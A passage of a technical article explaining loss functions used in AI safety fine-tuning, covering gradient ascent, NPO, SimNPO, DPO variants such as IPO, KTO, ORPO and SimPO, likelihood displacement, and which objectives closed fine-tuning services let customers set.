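# Custom loss functions for unlearning, representation rerouting and regularized fine-tuning of frontier models

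## Loss functions and what closed fine-tuning services let users set

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a narrower purpose. The result depends on the data and on the loss function (also called the objective), a formula that turns the model's behaviour on those data into a single number, the loss. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it processes text. Training on the same documents can therefore teach a model to imitate them or to avoid imitating them, depending on the loss function.

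Much AI safety research involves designing new loss functions. Unlearning losses aim to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Representation rerouting changes the internal computations that lead to a harmful answer. Regularized fine-tuning adds a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point while it learns something new. Anyone with enough hardware can use these losses on an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer runs the training, and the customer usually supplies data and picks a loss from a short list.

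### From log-probabilities to a weight update

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which may break into "com", "put" and "ation". For the text so far, the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, written z, and a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

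p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which becomes tiny as the answer gets longer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11, or about −2.41. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely answer.

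The standard loss for language models is cross-entropy. For a single token it is the negative log-probability of the token that the training text contains:

L = −log p(target token | preceding tokens)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the text so far is "The sky is", and the training example continues with "grey". The model's logits are 2 for "blue", 1 for "grey" and 0 for "green". Softmax gives "grey" a probability of 0.245, so the loss is −log 0.245, or 1.41.

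The gradient shows how the loss would change if any one number in the model changed slightly. For cross-entropy, the gradient at each token's logit is that token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the target. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves against the gradient. With a learning rate of 1, one step goes as follows.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
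|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2.000 | 0.665 | +0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| grey | 1.000 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| green | 0.000 | 0.090 | +0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.60. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same step would raise "grey" only to 0.271. Real training uses much smaller steps and averages the gradient over a batch of examples.

Training changes the logits only by changing the model's weights. Each layer uses its weights to compute a vector of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's vector. If the last activation vector in the example is (0.6, 0.8) and the two output weights for "grey" are also 0.6 and 0.8, the logit for "grey" is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, as in the table. The gradient for those two weights is the gradient at the logit times the activations, which is −0.755 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (−0.453, −0.604). Subtracting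 this gradient from the weights gives (1.053, 1.404), which raises the logit to 1.755, as in the table. In a real model, this calculation continues backwards through every layer, a process called backpropagation.

Fine-tuning services often leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 correction BA needs only about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that its service uses LoRA, but describes the method a little loosely, as approximating the original matrix with a lower-rank one. In standard LoRA, only the change to the matrix has low rank.

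Some losses also need a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training, to measure how much the new model has changed. With LoRA, the reference model takes little extra memory, because switching off LoRA's correction to the weights restores the original model.

### The objectives on the menu

OpenAI's service has offered the widest documented choice. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the reference for its job interface, has three methods: supervised, DPO and reinforcement.

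In supervised fine-tuning the customer uploads prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. The usual loss is cross-entropy summed over the answer:

L = −Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the answer's token at position t, and wₜ is a weight that decides whether the token counts. The customer sets the number of epochs (complete passes through the data), the batch size (examples per model update) and a multiplier on the learning rate. In conversations with several turns, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, the customer may also give each assistant message a weight of 0 or 1, where 0 switches off training on that message. The weight field does not accept −1, which would give the simplest unlearning loss by reversing the gradient and pushing the message's probability down.

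Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* links to the 2023 paper that introduced the method. Its loss first measures how much the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with the reference model:

m = [log p(y⁺|x) − log p_ref(y⁺|x)] − [log p(y⁻|x) − log p_ref(y⁻|x)]

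L = −log σ(β·m), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the preferred answer's log-probability then rises from −20 to −19 and the rejected answer's falls from −18 to −21, m becomes 1 + 3 = 4. With beta (β) at 0.1, the loss is then 0.513, and moving further from the reference can still reduce it considerably. With beta at 0.5, the loss is only 0.127, and moving further would reduce it little. A high beta therefore keeps the model closer to its old behaviour.

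The providers describe beta in the same way. OpenAI accepts values from 0 to 2 and calls high ones conservative. Microsoft gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5 and notes that a smaller beta lets the model drift further. Google advises 0.01 to 0.5 in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* and warns that a beta of 0 stops the model from learning. At β = 0, the loss stays at 0.693 whatever the model does, so the gradient is zero. Lowering beta therefore makes tuning more aggressive only if beta stays above zero.

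DPO lets a customer submit text for the model to make less likely, which supervised fine-tuning does not. Each rejected response must be paired with a preferred one, and the loss depends only on the difference between how much their log-probabilities have changed from the reference model. The loss can therefore fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

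Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces example answers with a score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the platform samples several answers to each prompt, runs the customer's grader on them, and applies a policy-gradient update that makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version of this update, the trainer subtracts the average score from each answer's score and multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the difference. For two answers with scores of 1 and 0, the factors are +0.5 and −0.5. If every answer gets the same score, all the factors are 0 and the model doesn't change. This fits OpenAI's advice that the method is useless for a model that always scores the minimum or always scores the maximum.

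The customer can choose a grader that compares strings, measures the similarity of two texts, runs a Python script or uses another model to assign a score, and can combine several graders in a formula. In OpenAI's example, a security questionnaire, the correctness of the verdict and the quality of the explanation each count for half the score. A Python grader receives text and returns a number, but OpenAI's algorithm determines how that number changes the weights, so the customer's code does not define the loss. The other settings for a reinforcement job cover the batch size, learning rate, epochs, evaluation schedule, exploration compute and reasoning effort. None of them sets the strength of a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

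After a DPO job, OpenAI also tests the new model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many examples in any category fail. This could stop researchers from deploying a model they deliberately made harmful in order to study it, even if they only needed a standard loss.

### What the services offered in late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference still listed the same three methods and had no field for a user's own loss. By then only existing customers could start jobs, and under OpenAI's timetable they lose that option on 6 January 2027. The models they could fine-tune were old, and OpenAI was already directing GPT-4.1 users to the GPT-6 series, which none of its fine-tuning guides lists.

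| Service and method | Closed models | What the customer supplies or sets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, supervised | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Example answers, message weights of 0 or 1, epochs, batch size, learning-rate multiplier |
| OpenAI, DPO | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Answer pairs, beta, epochs, batch size, learning-rate multiplier |
| OpenAI, reinforcement | o4-mini | Prompts, graders, reasoning effort and the training settings described above |

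Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, extends reinforcement fine-tuning to one more model. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as in private preview.

Google was adding models while OpenAI withdrew. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record general availability of supervised fine-tuning for four models from the faster, cheaper Flash line: Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Four Gemini 4 models also reached general availability in those two months, but none appears in a tuning entry.

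Google Cloud's *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* confirms that Google's preference tuning is DPO. That post covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and the sample code in Google's newer instructions uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. The customer sets beta, the number of epochs, the learning-rate multiplier and the adapter size, which determines how many weights the job trains. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* lists permitted adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and says the data must be text.

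Reinforcement fine-tuning at Google works much as it does at OpenAI, with the provider supplying the update. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* limits it to Gemini 3.5 Flash, with LoRA adapters and a reward function that the customer defines. Since September, a preview in Google's web console has accepted rewards written in Python or produced by a model.

AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) announces reinforcement learning for Nova Lite 2.0, one of Amazon's closed models, and for open-weight models such as Qwen 3.6 27B and GPT-OSS-20B. Training runs in SageMaker AI, Amazon's machine-learning platform, which manages the loop from sampling to checkpoints. Customers can deploy the finished model on Bedrock, the Amazon service through which most customers call hosted models. The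 announcement does not cover training jobs inside Bedrock, so it does not show which objectives those jobs accept.

### What a loss needs as input

Bucknall and Trager treat fine-tuning with a custom loss as a separate form of access from supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. They define it as training on a loss that the researcher provides, such as a standard loss with extra terms that penalize or reward certain behaviour. They also include control over which parts of the model stay frozen in this form of access. How hard it is to provide depends largely on what the loss takes as input.

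A grader needs only finished text. Cross-entropy and DPO need only one number per token, the probability of that token in text that has already been written. In the example above, cross-entropy used the 0.245 for "grey" and ignored how the rest was divided between "blue" and "green". Supporting another loss that uses the same numbers would require little more from the service, even if the formula is new.

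A comparison with the reference model can require the whole next-token distribution. The usual measure, KL divergence, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, multiplies it by the new probability, and adds up the results for all tokens. For the single training step in the table, the KL divergence is about 0.22, and computing it requires the probabilities of all three tokens before and after the step. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and the calculation is repeated at every position in the text. A service must do this calculation on its own machines, send out a very large number of probabilities, or use an estimate from samples.

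To use a loss on activations, a researcher chooses a layer and penalizes, for example, the distance between its activation vector on a hazardous text and a target vector. The developer's machines already compute these activations whenever the model processes text, but none of the job settings described above lets a customer choose a layer or set a target for it.

The most demanding losses depend on how the model would respond to further training. For example, a developer may want an unlearned model to resist attempts to teach it the removed material again. Training can simulate such an attack by copying the weights, taking a few steps on hazardous text, measuring how much of the ability returns, and changing the original weights so that less returns next time. This loop requires temporary copies of the model, the ability to take and undo training steps, and, in the most exact versions, a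 gradient computed back through the simulated steps. Developers can't run it through a service that accepts a file and returns a finished model.

### Where data can replace a loss, and where it cannot

Training data can sometimes substitute for a missing loss. A customer who wants to limit drift but cannot set a KL penalty can sample answers from the original model and mix them into the training file. On average, cross-entropy on those samples equals the KL divergence of the new model from the original (weighted by the original's probabilities) plus a constant that training cannot change. Supervised fine-tuning on the mixed file therefore includes the penalty, and the share of sampled answers controls its strength. The substitution is sound, although the estimate is noisy and the samples must cover the situations that matter.

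It fails for activations, and the toy model shows why. Its last activation vector was (0.6, 0.8). A second model could double every activation in that layer and halve every output weight. The vector would become (1.2, 1.6) and the weights for "grey" would become (0.3, 0.4), so the logit would still be 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The logits for all other tokens would also be unchanged on every prompt, so the two models would give identical probabilities and, with the same random draws, identical text.

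Cross-entropy therefore has the same value for both models on any file a customer could upload. The DPO loss is also the same for both if they share a reference model, and a grader would score the same answers the same way. A loss on the length of the activation vector would differ, because the length is 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. Real networks have more layers, and their internals can be changed in many more ways without affecting the output. Fine-tuning on data will usually change the activations as a side effect, but the customer can't control or measure that change through the service.

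## Losses on output probabilities: gradient ascent and preference objectives, 2022–2026

Many losses used in safety research need only token probabilities, not activations. The simplest one for unlearning is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of cross-entropy so that training makes a text less likely.

### Gradient ascent on memorized text

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) proposed gradient ascent as a low-compute way to delete personal information from a language model without retraining it. They tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. Their forget sets came from a public list of 15,000 passages, each 200 tokens long, that are fairly easy to extract from such models. The main experiment removed 32 passages at once, and the results are averages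 over five random draws.

Two scores measured how much the model had memorized. Memorization accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most likely next token is the one in the passage. For extraction likelihood, the model continues the passage from many cut-off points, and the score is the share of 10-token runs in its continuations that match the real text. A set of passages counted as forgotten when both scores fell below their averages on 10,000 passages the model had never seen.

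| GPT-Neo size | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorization accuracy (%) | Nine benchmarks (accuracy, %) | Four dialogue tasks (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model lost almost nothing, while the smallest lost most of its conversational ability, as measured by F1, the word overlap between its replies and reference replies. The damage also depended on the content of the passages. Ten epochs on eight passages from patent documents lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's benchmark performance by 4.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for Enron emails.

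Jang and colleagues found that removing 128 passages at once substantially damaged performance at every model size, but removing the same passages in four successive batches of 32 barely changed it. However, the later paper *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier methods degrade a model significantly over successive rounds of removal.

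The test for forgetting is also incomplete, because it checks whether the old text is gone but not what replaces it. In one example, the 1.3-billion-parameter model could complete a publisher's list of addresses word for word before unlearning. Afterward, it reproduced about 3 percent of the rest of the list, followed by strings such as "PublishersPublishers". This output passes the test, although a model that had never seen the list would be unlikely to write it.

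### Why gradient ascent can wreck a model

Ordinary training slows down because the gradient at the target token's logit shrinks to zero as the token's probability approaches 1. Gradient ascent flips the sign of this gradient, so it becomes 1 minus the probability and grows as the token becomes less likely.

In the earlier example, the text so far is "The sky is" and "grey" has a probability of 0.245. With a learning rate of 1, the first step of gradient ascent lowers the logit for "grey" by 0.755. After three steps the probability is about 0.002, and the fourth step lowers the logit by 0.998. The loss has no minimum, so the logit keeps falling by about 1 per step for as long as training runs, long after the model has stopped producing the word.

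The damage spreads because different texts use the same weights. Suppose training changes only the output weights, and the last activation vector for "The sky is" is (0.6, 0.8), as before. Ten steps lower the logit for "grey" by about 9.7. In another sentence, whose activation vector is (0.8, 0.6), the same ten steps lower it by about 9.3. The model can now hardly write "grey" there either, even if it is the right word.

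The usual remedy is to add a retain term, which rewards the model for keeping its behaviour on other texts:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

Gradient difference, the most common version, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set, and a coefficient λ sets the balance between them. Another version replaces the cross-entropy with the KL divergence between the original and new models on the retain set. The retain term can counteract the damage from gradient ascent only on texts similar to those in the retain set, and the forget term still has no minimum.

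### TOFU's invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on fictitious people, because it is hard to know how a model would behave if it had never been trained on text about a given real person. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned a model only on the remaining authors, to show how it behaves without having seen the others.

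TOFU's score for forgetting starts with a truth ratio for each question. This ratio divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the correct one, after adjusting for length. For example, one question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, where the correct answer is historical fiction and a false one is romance. A model that knows the author gives a low ratio.

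A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the comparison model, and its p-value is the forget quality. A value near 1 means the test found no difference, and researchers usually treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. However, a high p-value doesn't prove that there is no difference. The test is also less likely to detect a difference of the same size on the 1 percent task, which has 40 questions, than on the 10 percent task, which has 400.

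Model utility measures how much knowledge the model keeps after unlearning. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores covering real authors, general facts and the invented authors not targeted for unlearning, so one score near zero pulls it close to zero.

Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, the KL version and training the model to answer "I don't know". None of them worked. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 1 percent of the authors, forget quality never rose above 0.01. On the larger tasks, the models that reached a high forget quality had become unusable, and one replied to a question about an author's plans with "running running running". Gradient difference did the most damage to knowledge close to the forget set. Answers about the other invented authors got much worse, those about real authors got somewhat worse, and those about world facts hardly changed.

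*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, looked for a loss whose push would weaken once a text had become unlikely, and found one inside DPO. DPO trains on pairs of answers, but an unlearning task supplies only rejected ones, namely the texts in the forget set, so Zhang and colleagues deleted the half of the formula that deals with the preferred answer. What remains depends on how far the unwanted answer's log-probability has moved from the reference:

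r = log p(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x)

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β·r) = (2/β) · log(1 + exp(β·r))

As the answer becomes less likely, r goes towards minus infinity and the loss approaches zero. The loss for gradient ascent is log p(y|x), which has no lower limit. The two gradients point in the same direction for any one answer, but NPO multiplies its gradient by a weight:

W = 2·exp(β·r) / (1 + exp(β·r))

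Before training, r is 0 and W is 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. After that, the weight falls.

| Change in the answer's log-probability (r) | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.538 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.238 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.755 | 0.013 |
| −100 | 1 | 0.538 | 0.00009 |

With β at 0.1, NPO's gradient for an answer whose log-probability has fallen by 50 is about one seventy-fifth as large as gradient ascent's. A smaller β brings NPO closer to gradient ascent, and the gradients become identical as β approaches 0. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO.

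Zhang and colleagues' experiments on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat are consistent with this. On the 1 percent task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then declined sharply. They found no pattern that predicts when this peak comes, which makes it hard to stop training at the right step. Under NPO, forget quality levelled off and stayed there. On the 5 percent task, only the NPO variants achieved a forget quality above 0.05, and on the 10 percent task, only NPO with a retain term did so while preserving most of the model's utility.

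NPO with a retain term could even remove 50 or 90 percent of the authors, with forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55. Zhang and colleagues gave the retain term a weight of 5 for the 50 percent task and 12 for the 90 percent task. With equal weights on both terms, forget quality on the 50 percent task was only around 0.001.

Surprisingly, a moderate retain term improved forgetting as well as utility. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this term preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers, as the comparison model does. Gradient ascent tends to produce gibberish, and training on "I don't know" can make a model say it doesn't know common facts.

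### Corrections to NPO

NPO's gradient shrinks as the model unlearns, and it can shrink too soon. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the gradients of NPO and gradient ascent and found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly, while NPO does less damage to the rest of the model.

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced a different weakness of NPO to its reference model. The weight NPO gives an answer depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen from the reference model's, not on how likely the answer still is. Suppose two answers both have a log-probability of −40, but one started at −2 because the model had memorized it well, and the other started at −20. With β at 0.1, their weights are 0.044 and 0.238, so NPO pushes the memorized answer less than a fifth as hard. On TOFU's 5 percent task, they found that NPO's forget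 quality was close to zero on strongly memorized answers. It was also lower on the shorter half of the answers (0.58) than on the longer half (0.81).

Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the answer's average log-probability per token:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−(β/|y|) · log p(y|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and γ is a margin that Fan and colleagues normally set to zero. The gradient weight now depends on the answer's current probability and is divided by its length. With β = 2 and an average log-probability of −0.1 per token, a 10-token answer starts with a weight of 0.090 and a 40-token answer with 0.0225. NPO would start both at 1, which is why its first steps can do as much harm as gradient ascent.

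| TOFU, 5 percent task | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap with correct answers about retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Trained without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO does better, but the last column is worrying for both methods. The overlap between the model's answers about retained authors and the correct ones fell by almost half. Utility fell by only 0.04 or 0.05 because it is an average, and several of the scores on real authors and world facts rose slightly.

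Results were weaker on real text, which Fan and colleagues tested with MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books. On the news task, NPO cut the model's score for reproducing articles word for word from 58.3 to 2.5, far below the 20.8 of a model retrained without them. Yet its score on questions about the same articles fell only from 62.9 to 56.9, while the retrained model scored 33.3. SimNPO lowered the question score to 44.8. Both losses removed the wording much more thoroughly than the knowledge, a natural result of penalizing the probability of particular strings. Fan and colleagues also reported that SimNPO withstands renewed training on the forgotten answers better than NPO does.

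Researchers still used SimNPO as a baseline in 2026, but not always with the same formula. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as having no explicit retain objective, whereas Fan and colleagues combine it with cross-entropy on a retain set. Results reported for "SimNPO" may therefore come from different losses.

Other methods avoid gradient ascent. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) replaces it with an inverted hinge loss and largely preserves utility on TOFU, where gradient difference loses much of it. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and forget the retain set, then subtracts its logits from the original model's to produce the unlearned output. This method reached a forget quality of 0.99 on TOFU's 1 percent task, but generating text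 requires running both models.

### Alternatives to DPO

Researchers have revised DPO many times, mostly to make models more helpful rather than for unlearning. The best-known revisions change its formula in a few places. In the table below, r and the DPO margin m are as defined earlier, and q is an answer's probability per token, exp(log p(y|x) / |y|).

| Objective | Loss for one example | Data | Reference model |
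|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β·m) | Pairs | Yes |
| IPO | (m − 1/(2β))² | Pairs | Yes |
| KTO | λ·[1 − σ(β·(r − z))] for a good answer, λ·[1 − σ(β·(z − r))] for a bad one | Single answers labelled good or bad | Yes |
| ORPO | −log q⁺ − λ·log σ(log odds q⁺ − log odds q⁻) | Pairs | No |
| SimPO | −log σ(β·log q⁺ − β·log q⁻ − γ) | Pairs | No |

IPO (identity preference optimization) addresses overfitting in DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a single judgement that one answer is better can keep pulling the model away from its reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO may then converge on a model that always gives the same answer. IPO instead sets a target for the margin, which is 5 when β is 0.1. If the margin grows from 5 to 50, DPO's loss falls from 0.474 to 0.007, while IPO's rises from 0 to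 2,025.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment, with a small set of choices and no text, in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a version of IPO to avoid such overfitting, because DPO's unlimited reward can overwhelm the KL penalty.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO still controls only the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. For example, if the target margin is 5, IPO's loss is zero when the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 30 and the rejected one's by 35, even though the model now almost never produces either answer.

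KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not pairs of answers. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The loss compares each answer's r with a baseline z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. Separate values of λ for good and bad answers can correct for having many more of one than the other. *MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to factual accuracy and describes it as robust to such imbalances. Zhang and colleagues note that the half of the formula for bad answers closely resembles NPO.

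*KTO* (2024) reports that its method matched or outperformed methods trained on pairs, even though a label carries less information than a comparison. It also concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. Its loss, given in full in *RainbowPO* (2024), combines cross-entropy on the preferred answer with a comparison of the two answers' odds, p / (1 − p). *ORPO* (2024) argues that comparing probabilities directly would suppress the rejected answer too strongly at this stage, when the model has not yet adapted to the domain. For example, suppose the preferred answer has a per-token probability of 0.8 and training aims for a ratio of 4. The rejected answer's probability must fall to 0.2 if the ratio is between probabilities, but only to 0.5 if it is between odds, because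 the odds are then 4 and 1.

SimPO (simple preference optimization), from which SimNPO takes its name, addresses a mismatch in DPO between training and generation. *MDPO* (2025), which builds on SimPO for mathematics, explains that DPO rewards a ratio to the reference model, although the model later generates text using only its own probabilities. SimPO rewards those probabilities directly and averages their logarithms over tokens so that length doesn't distort the comparison. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a 10-token answer has a log-probability of −6.9 and a 20-token answer −13.9, but both average −0.69 per token. The margin γ requires the preferred answer to win by a minimum amount.

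*SimPO* (2024) reports consistently better results than existing methods, and it saves memory because it needs no reference model. It acknowledges that DPO can save the same memory by running the reference model separately. SimPO's loss also has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, which may matter more than memory for safety work.

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and all the losses in the table can be computed from log-probabilities alone. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* documents a hosted service that passes log-probabilities to a user's own function.

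### When DPO lowers the preferred answer

The DPO loss can fall even when both answers become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". This is harmless if the probability moves from "Yes" to "yes", for example, but they showed that it can also move to answers with the opposite meaning.

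The first experiment was as small as possible, with one training prompt and single-token answers. The preferred token's probability still fell by at least 0.21 in every reported setting.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
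| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

This happens because each token has a vector of output weights, and DPO moves the model's activations in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. When two tokens have similar meanings, the part their vectors share cancels out.

In a toy model with two activations, "No" has the output weights (1, 0), "Never" has (1.2, 0.5) and "Yes" has (−1, 0). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−0.2, −0.5). Moving the activations by that amount lowers the logit for "Never" by 0.49 and the logit for "No" by 0.2. This increases the logit for "No" relative to "Never", as DPO is designed to do, but it also raises the logit for "Yes" by 0.2.

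Razin and colleagues found that safety training with DPO can make a model refuse harmful requests less often. They took harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, sampled two answers to each from the model itself, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. When both answers were of the same kind, a separate reward model chose between them. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, although it was meant to raise them. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and some of that probability went to harmful answers.

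Razin and colleagues derived a score, called centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), that predicts which preference pairs will lower the preferred answer's probability during training. For each answer, they add up the activation vectors from which the model predicts the tokens. The score is the inner product of the two sums, minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. When they trained models on subsets of a general preference dataset, subsets with higher scores consistently led to larger falls in that probability, while subsets with low scores raised it.

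Training on only the 5 percent of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the loss of refusals. Adding cross-entropy on the preferred answer to the DPO loss also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate further. A customer of a closed service can do neither directly, because computing CHES requires activations and the documented DPO settings have no field for an extra loss term. The customer can still choose pairs that contain one refusal and one harmful answer, which tended to have lower scores. DPO on more varied answers labelled by people caused no displacement.

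The experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement may often be benign in general instruction training. Switching to another loss may not help, since they found the same problem with IPO. They left KTO and ORPO to future work.

Under softmax, pushing one token down raises the logits of the others in proportion to the probabilities they already have. In the sky example, one step of gradient ascent on "green" raises "blue" by 0.665 and "grey" by 0.245. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this as the squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability from almost every answer to the one the model was already most confident about. The effect is dangerous if that answer is harmful, and is a reason to push down the rejected answer less strongly.

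The same work recounts a stronger claim, that DPO must always make the preferred answer less likely, but Razin and colleagues saw preferred answers become more likely in some subsets. The claim relies on the average change in log-probability being equal to the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. That holds for an average over all answers the reference model would write, but preferred answers are only a selection from these, so their average can still rise.

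The harm is easy to see in mathematics, where few answers are correct, so probability taken from a correct answer usually goes to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning. Its method, ComPO, handles preference pairs with a low margin between the two answers. ComPO estimates updates from comparisons instead of following the gradient of a loss, and it can be combined with SimPO.

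*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) modifies the DPO loss itself. The new loss, SquaredPO, in effect raises beta for a preferred answer whose probability is falling, which pulls the answer back towards the reference. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63 percent kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21 percent under SquaredPO. These figures cover only answers that had already begun to fall, so they don't measure how often SquaredPO prevents a decline from starting.

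The older remedy of adding cross-entropy on the preferred answer remains in use. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied DPO with this term and saw little of the usual decline. It did not run the same training without the term, so the decline might not have appeared even without it.

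## Representation misdirection for unlearning, from 2024

The MUSE results showed that losses on output probabilities can remove a text's wording from a model but leave much of the knowledge the text contained. This is a serious weakness when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, because a user can ask about the same procedure in more ways than any forget set can cover.

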